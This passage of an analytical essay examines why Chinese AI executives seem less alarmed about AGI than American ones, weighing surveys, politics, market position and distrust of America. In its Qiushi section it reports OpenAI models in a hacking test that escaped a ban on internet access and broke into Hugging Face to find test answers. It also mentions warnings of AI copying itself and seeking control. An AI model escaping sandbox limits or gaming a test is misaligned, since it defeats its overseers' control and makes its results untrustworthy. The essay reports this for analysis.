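Before DeepSeek or Moonshot existed, Chinese-educated researchers were more inclined than American-educated ones to believe that AGI was near. This counts against the view that belief in AGI spread from California. It counts less against the lineage explanation, which concerns a few founders and their friends. Most American academics in 2016 were outside those circles and considered their worries fringe. The regional figures also cover only when researchers expected AGI, and someone who expected it in 28 years may have looked forward to it.

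The sample is also weak evidence of what researchers in China think, because Grace and colleagues sorted people by where they had studied as undergraduates, and many of those from Asia were working elsewhere by 2016. Chinese researchers who publish at international conferences, read English and answer a survey from an Oxford-linked team may not be typical of their colleagues either.

Their much larger 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading conferences and journals. As a whole, the respondents gave an even chance of such machines by 2047, roughly the date that the Asian group gave in 2016. The survey's usually quoted figures on extinction combine all regions, so we can't tell from them whether Chinese researchers are less worried.

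Those figures also show how much answers can depend on wording. The median was 5% for extinction from AI in general, but 10% when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, even though one cause of extinction cannot be more likely than all causes combined. Mentioning loss of control apparently made extinction easier to imagine. A Chinese questionnaire that used the ambiguous word 安全 could shift the answers at least as much.

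Respondents in China may also hesitate to answer honestly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested this in a 2024 article on support for the Communist Party. More than 90% of their Chinese respondents expressed support when asked directly. In list experiments, which conceal each person's answer, support fell to between 50% and 70%. Opinions about AI are surely less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, but the result shows how far private and public views can differ.

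A list experiment on loss of control would need many researchers. If 400 took part, 200 with each version of the list, and the number of statements they agreed with had a standard deviation of about one, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages would be √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so an estimate that half of them feared loss of control would be compatible with anything from 30% to 70%. A direct question to the same 400 people would have a margin of about 5 points, but they would have more reason to hide their views.

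### What ordinary people want from AI

Xiao Ge, Jeanne Tsai and colleagues based *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) on the psychological theory that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see the two as connected and influencing each other. They asked European American, African American and Chinese participants to imagine AI systems for purposes such as managing a home, teaching or protecting forests from fire, and to say what they would want from these systems.

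Chinese participants cared less about controlling the AI and more about feeling connected to it, and they were more willing to let it influence them. European Americans preferred an AI that stayed under control and had less influence, and African Americans fell in between. If executives share these preferences, a Chinese founder might find a machine with purposes of its own less disturbing from the start.

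That stretches the result a long way. Wanting a friendly relationship with the system that runs the heating doesn't imply being willing to let a superintelligence run the world. Average differences between groups also predict little about individuals, and founders of AI companies are hardly typical of their countries. The Chinese government puts great weight on keeping AI controllable, regardless of what ordinary people would like in their homes.

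Chinese respondents to opinion polls are much more enthusiastic about AI in general than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Edelman's 2025 survey on trust found that 72% of people in China and 32% in the United States trusted AI. Both companies poll online, and Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Some Chinese respondents may also be repeating their government's optimism.

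Chinese executives who sound confident about AI and American executives who sound worried are at least in line with their own customers' attitudes. But the Ipsos question can't separate people who fear losing control of AI from those who don't, because even Amodei could honestly agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

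## Could politics, market position or distrust of America explain the same facts?

Polls and leaked remarks can suggest that Chinese executives are calm about AGI, but they can't show why. What the executives read and whom they know is only one possible cause. They might be afraid to speak, their companies might be too far behind to have encountered the danger, or they might dismiss the warnings because they come from Americans. Any of these would produce roughly the public record we have, but each would also leave other evidence that we can look for.

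### What may a Chinese executive say?

If political limits explain why Chinese executives are silent about the risks of AGI, the executives should be alarmed in private and sometimes say so when they feel safe. The lineage explanation predicts that they will be calm in private too. Liang Wenfeng expressed no alarm at a closed meeting with investors, which is the best private evidence available, but he is only one executive and this was only one meeting.

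Chinese law and policy allow discussion of the risks of AGI. In September 2024 a government standards committee warned in an AI safety framework that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024) of Fudan University wrote in a Chinese technology journal that the final stage of AI's existential risk might be human extinction. Another Fudan team, under the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, prepared a report on risk in the age of superintelligence for the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, with advisers from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a national standards institute and universities. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, has published on catastrophic risk for years.

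Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that China must ensure AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Asia Society reports that a leading safety researcher joked on the sidelines that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

Company heads may still face tighter limits than professors. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership. A professor who warns officials is therefore doing part of his job, while a chief executive who gives the same warning is telling officials who want AI in nearly every industry that his product may be unsafe.

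Chinese business people also know that a careless public remark can hurt them and their companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. Within days the regulators stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant, which would have been the largest in history, and he stayed out of public view for months. In May 2021 Wang Xing of Meituan posted a Tang-dynasty poem about an emperor who burned books. Investors took it as criticism of the government, and Meituan's shares fell sharply. According to Asia Society, the state now owns part of Liang's company, DeepSeek.

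But Ma had attacked regulators, and investors thought Wang had attacked the leadership. Neither man got into trouble for warning about a technology. The directors of state-backed laboratories are a closer comparison, because they oversee the training of large models and depend on officials at least as much as any founder does. Some of them speak openly about safety. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argues for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He may have changed his mind, or prefer to stay close to official policy.

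According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts in China avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines, and prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. Experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet reached a clear opinion. The essay also argues that their warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most of the speeches and articles it cites are in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some experts may still want to be seen as part of a worldwide class of far-sighted scientists.

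Politics seems to affect what executives pay attention to more than what they hide. Alvin Wang Graylin, who reported on the Shanghai conference for Asia Society, found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance duty, not a research priority. Regulators care mainly about information security and keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest in it. A company that hires people to meet such rules will learn very little about loss of control, so a chief executive who doesn't mention that risk isn't necessarily hiding a worry about it.

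Since July 2026, an executive with that worry could have expressed it by quoting Xi. Yet when Z.ai and Tencent talked about self-improving AI in November, they presented it as a goal or as common sense. This counts against the idea that fear of the authorities is all that keeps Chinese executives quiet, though a few months is not long for people to drop an old habit of caution.

### Leaders and followers

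Xu Zhijun of Huawei predicted that Chinese developers would see the dangers once their technology was good enough. On this view, running the most capable models is what alarms executives, regardless of what they have read, so their alarm should grow as their company nears the frontier.

If Chinese companies are fast followers, as Martin Chorzempa describes them, they have a reason not to worry while they are behind, because they expect to copy American solutions to the hard problems of alignment. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new generation of models has a 5% chance of failing in some unforeseen way, and that the rest of the industry learns about the failure and its cure within three months. Over ten generations, a company that always goes first has about a 40% chance of meeting at least one such failure unprepared (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). A company six months behind has almost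 no chance of this, because another company has always met the problem already. It loses that protection once its lag falls below three months, so we would expect its executives to become alarmed late and rather suddenly.

The fast-follower plan works only if the first failure leaves the follower unharmed. An AI system that escaped control in California and spread through the internet would reach China too. An executive who relies on coming second must already think that failures will be local and fixable, which Dario Amodei doubts. The fast-follower explanation therefore assumes part of the difference in belief that it is meant to explain.

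Chinese writers also use the word "follower", but critically. In *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a magazine from the publisher of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (2026) complained in June that China had long been used to "follow-style innovation", improving on approaches that others had pioneered, and wanted the country to lead instead.

By then some Chinese companies were close behind the leaders. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay on AI and global governance, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou also reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 that summer on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, the best result in the world, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

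If closeness to the frontier causes alarm, Moonshot and Z.ai should have become two of the most worried companies in China. Tang Jie's concern about human oversight of self-improving systems fits that prediction, but Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. A company frightened by what its model could do to other people's software would probably have kept the weights private.

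Someone who shares Xu's view can reply that test scores make Chinese companies look closer to American ones than they are, because American executives see their strongest models months before the public does. One of the two OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July was unreleased, so no outsider could have seen it misbehave beforehand. By this argument, a Chinese company could match the best public model and still not have one strong enough to frighten its executives.

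The American side is harder to explain this way. Shane Legg first warned of the risks in 2011 and Sam Altman in 2015, when neither had a frontier model. Experience with strong models may explain why Amodei became more worried in 2026, but it can't explain why the first warnings came when they did.

Market position could also give executives a commercial reason to keep quiet. Graylin reports that text models earn little inside China and that foreign demand has become the labs' main source of growth. The labs attract foreign customers with cheap models that anyone can download. A company that sells this way cannot easily say publicly that such models might escape control, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of strangers have copied.

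This incentive works against the effect Xu expects. As a company approaches the frontier, its executives may have more to fear and also more sales to lose by saying so. Anyone who explains Chinese executives' calm by market position has to say which effect is stronger. Otherwise, the explanation would fit whether executives voiced more concern or less.

Chinese labs also have a less frightening idea of what they are building. Graylin found that they define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An executive who thinks of AGI this way could reach the frontier and regard the result as a better product.

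### Why distrust the messenger?

Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese companies have more chips, because labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. This argument serves the interests of people who want chips, but it also shows how American warnings can sound insincere to people whose supplies the American government restricts.

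If distrust of America explains why Chinese executives are calm about AGI, they should take the same warning more seriously when it comes from somebody they trust. What they have read would matter little, since a person can know Bostrom's argument well and still think Anthropic is using it as a weapon.

Zhang gives the fullest account of this distrust. She wrote it just after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had frightened many Americans but left most Chinese observers sceptical. Political analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as their American counterparts, but they use balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American executives do. They also look for a coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades. She does not fault their methods, but thinks the analysts miss how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly they quarrel with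 each other.

At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's outlook to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. Amodei believes that democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI could multiply a nation's power, so he wants democracies to stay ahead and supports restrictions on chip sales to China. The man was baffled. "It's this straightforward?" he said, and asked what else there was.

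Zhang finds that technologists have reacted more angrily than the analysts. They grew up believing that they shared techno-utopian hopes and business sense with their American counterparts, and are now finding that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Readers overwhelmingly sided with Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek when he attacked Anthropic in his blog post. Some called the company "techno-fascist" and "barely human", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism.

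Anthropic had given Chinese AI researchers specific reasons for hostility. In September 2025 it stopped selling its models to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who worked there, left that autumn for Google DeepMind. He wrote that the company's statements about China were about 40% of his reason for leaving. He went to another laboratory trying to build AGI, so he was objecting to Anthropic's politics and not to the goal. An engineer in Hangzhou who hears Amodei ask the world to slow down has already heard him ask for China to have fewer chips. If both countries slowed and only China was short of chips, the American lead would last longer.

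Yet Chinese outlets hostile to Washington have repeated the American warnings with little sign of disbelief. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a report from Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"; 观察者网, 2026) retells Jakub Pachocki's essay for a nationalist readership. The article says that nobody has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning AI systems, and that people may be losing their understanding and control of AI.

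Chinese readers who distrust America have no reason to think American AI is safe. Zhong Yan (2026), a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website, used OpenAI's July break-in to argue that the American preference for letting the market decide could let AI go badly wrong. Distrust thus seems to make people more likely to reject American calls for a slowdown than American warnings about AI. An executive could accept that AI might escape control and still refuse to stop, because he thinks the people asking him to would carry on. Graylin found that people in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

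Fang Zhouzi (2026), a science writer known in China for exposing academic fraud, thinks people who expect extinction have seen too much science fiction. But he regards loss of control as a real and growing danger now that AI can write its own code. He also repeats a joke by the head of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models had broken into, that hearing AI companies describe the danger of AI is like hearing an air-conditioner salesman describe global warming. That executive is a Frenchman who built his company in the United States, and many Americans also see the warnings as marketing. Suspicion of the companies' motives is common in both countries, but only in China is it combined with suspicion of the United States.

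Distrust also came too late to be the original cause. Liang was already describing AGI as an inspiring goal in May 2023, more than two years before Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned customers. Distrust may now keep Chinese executives from being persuaded of the risks, but they were calm about them before it grew this strong.

### Tokyo and Paris

Looking at executives in other countries is a rough way to test these explanations, because the possible causes occur there in different combinations. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted at a conference in Barcelona in 2017 that a computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people could arrive in about ten years, and that he had been born to make it happen.

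Son has no known tie to the rationalists or to effective altruism. He does have ties to California and its ideas, since he studied at Berkeley in the 1970s, talks about the "singularity" and has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. Still, his case suggests that an executive can come to expect superintelligence without being part of the networks. He doesn't seem to dread it. In Barcelona he said that superintelligence would be a partner to people if they used it in a good spirit, and a risk if they misused it. That is consistent with the view that the networks mainly contributed fear of AI, and that ambition for it had many other sources.

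Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that the rhetoric about AGI was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in it. Before he co-founded Mistral in 2023, he had spent almost three years at DeepMind, whose founders talked about superintelligence from the start, but working there did not persuade him.

Mensch's business position is much like that of the heads of Chinese labs, but he is free to sound alarmed and did not grow up with the *Analects* or the *Dao De Jing*. Mistral is smaller than the leading American labs and trails them, lets people download many of its models, and sells to Europeans who do not want to depend on American suppliers. His calm therefore counts in favour of the commercial version of the market-position argument.

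Mensch resembles Liang only up to a point, because he dismisses AGI, whereas Liang has built a company to reach it. Two well-known men are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Son attracts attention because his forecasts are extreme, and less outspoken Japanese executives might not share his views.

### The *Qiushi* article

If the networks are the only source of the fear, it should stay rare where they are weak. The most striking sign that it can spread without them is *Qiushi*'s warning in November 2026 that AI itself could threaten human survival. Ministers use the journal to explain policy. That April, according to Trivium China (2026), it carried a long piece by the minister of state security, who by contrast named the technology contest between great powers among the threats to China and wrote about AI's effects on warfare.

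Readers disagree about how much weight to give the *Qiushi* article. Matt Sheehan stresses how strong its language is for such an outlet, but jacquesthibs reports a doubt about the wording. The article used 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese term for I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, whose last two characters mean an explosion like that of a bomb. The looser word matters less because the article also contains the sentence about human survival, which makes it hard to read as harmless.

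The article's date may also matter, because a few days later Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and then announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The article might have been meant to prepare officials for those talks. If so, it is better evidence of a diplomatic position than of a new fear, although a government can have both.

Two weeks after the article, People's Daily printed an essay on controllable AI by Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences. He mentions systems running out of control once, in a list with false outputs, misuse of data and deepfakes, and does not mention human survival. He recommends monitoring, audits and clearer legal duties for companies. If the leadership had adopted *Qiushi*'s warning as its line, this essay in the Party's main newspaper would probably have repeated it. But one provincial official's essay can't show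 that the leadership had rejected the warning.

Earlier pieces from the same publisher show how the warning came about. In a June essay, Yang Jianlei described AI as a new tool of production and blamed the panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology. On July 15, *Qiushi* published a commentary by Wen Ping (2026) whose title means "Let technology always remain a human tool". On July 19, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website listed biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data as the risks that needed attention.

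Five days later the same website carried Zhong Yan's piece about OpenAI. It described two models taking a hacking test that barred them from direct internet access. The models used a flaw to get online, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into it. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He retold Bostrom's story of the paperclip maximiser to explain how a machine without malice could do this. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the odds of losing control, reported Yann LeCun's objections, and wrote that more and more people regarded the risk as real.

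An accident seems to have made the subject urgent, as accidents did for China's nuclear power stations and high-speed trains. But Zhong explained the accident with an example from Oxford and a number from Toronto. The networks did not need to recruit him, because their arguments were already in print when the accident made them useful. In August a Sina Finance column explained existential risk and longtermism to Chinese investors by summarising the work of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed two years earlier.

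### How scientists carried the idea

The articles in the Party's journals followed years of work by Chinese scientists. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, trace the official interest in catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The group gained standing in 2023 because Chinese scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and China took part in the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

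In February 2025 members of this group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the cabinet. Singer and colleagues see the association as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread into a very different political system and change form as they do.

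They don't claim that the ideas have spread widely. The association mainly represents China abroad and, when they wrote, did not itself test Chinese models. They think the government supported it largely to gain a voice in international discussions. An executive at DeepSeek could have ignored the association.

Some of these scientists go as far as the Americans do. In January 2026 People's Daily printed a dialogue, 彭 and 曾 (2026), between its commentator Peng Fei (彭飞) and Zeng Yi (曾毅), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng thought the main current method of teaching models human values, which relies on human feedback, would probably fail with a superintelligence. He wanted an international body with the power to act, and said he would rather slow down a little than lead humanity into a danger it could not recover from. In February China Daily ran an English version with the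 words "Better slow than sorry" in the headline.

The scientists had contact with the Western networks. Zeng had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Yao and Zhang Yaqin founded a series of international dialogues on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023, and Western safety organisations have run the meetings. The networks therefore helped the belief reach Beijing, but through conferences and joint statements rather than the friendships, donors and shared houses that surrounded the American founders.

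In China this route reaches professors and officials first. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, the scientists at the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, warned about misuse, saying that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. Graylin thinks Chinese officials will respond more readily to proposals about misuse than to talk of machines beyond human control, so the scientists may get further with the government by leaving out what worries Amodei most.

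### The precedent of climate change

China's leaders have changed their minds about a global danger before. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that they first treated climate change as mostly someone else's problem and later came to believe in it. China helped found the United Nations' scientific panel on climate in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on emissions while its factories were having blackouts. Some Chinese commentators called the issue a "low-carbon conspiracy" meant to hold back the country's development. People who distrust Anthropic today make much the same accusation.

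Chan dates the change to a four-year study by twelve government agencies, published in 2006. It found that climate change was already threatening China's food supply through worsening droughts and other damage. Chinese officials were now describing the danger as a Chinese problem. Talk of a conspiracy stopped after 2011, when the Five-Year Plan made clean technology a priority, though Chan notes that censorship may have contributed. He concludes that to take large AI risks seriously, China's leaders need to see them as a domestic concern rather than a foreign demand, but do not need to expect superintelligence soon.

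Accepting that the danger was real was a separate step from accepting limits. In 2007, a year after the study appeared, Hu Jintao still insisted that rich countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries had to put growth ahead of everything else. An executive or official could likewise agree with Amodei about loss of control and still refuse to slow down.

The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. Droughts were already measurable, but the loss of control that people fear from a superintelligence has not happened yet. Acting on climate change was also profitable for China, which could sell solar panels and electric cars and import less oil. Caution about AI would mostly cost Chinese companies money, at least until customers pay more for safer models. The change on climate was also slow, with eighteen years between the founding of the climate panel and the Chinese study.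 A similar delay after the Bletchley summit would last until 2041.

Chan is writing about policymakers, and we would learn little about executives' beliefs from the same process. The founder of a Chinese solar company may fear climate change or may only want the subsidies. If the Party decides that AI threatens human survival, the heads of Chinese labs will probably start to say so, but their statements will be no better evidence of what they believe than their silence is now.

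The table sets the main prediction of each explanation against the facts that bear on it most directly.

| Explanation | Main prediction | Facts that fit | Facts that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Executives who met the networks' ideas worry, in private as well as in public | Legg, Musk and Altman were alarmed early; Liang was calm among investors | Zuckerberg and Mensch had contact and stayed calm |
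| Political limits | Chinese executives are alarmed in private | Jack Ma's treatment gave company heads reason for caution | Liang showed no private alarm; professors, laboratory directors and *Qiushi* warn openly |
| Market position | Alarm rises as a company nears the frontier | Amodei grew more worried as models improved; Mensch is calm at a company that trails | Legg and Altman were alarmed before they had strong models; Z.ai gave away a model that led the world on a hacking test |
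| Distrust of America | Chinese readers reject warnings that come from Americans | Many Chinese technologists dismiss Amodei's warnings | Nationalist media repeat American warnings; Liang was calm before the hostility peaked |
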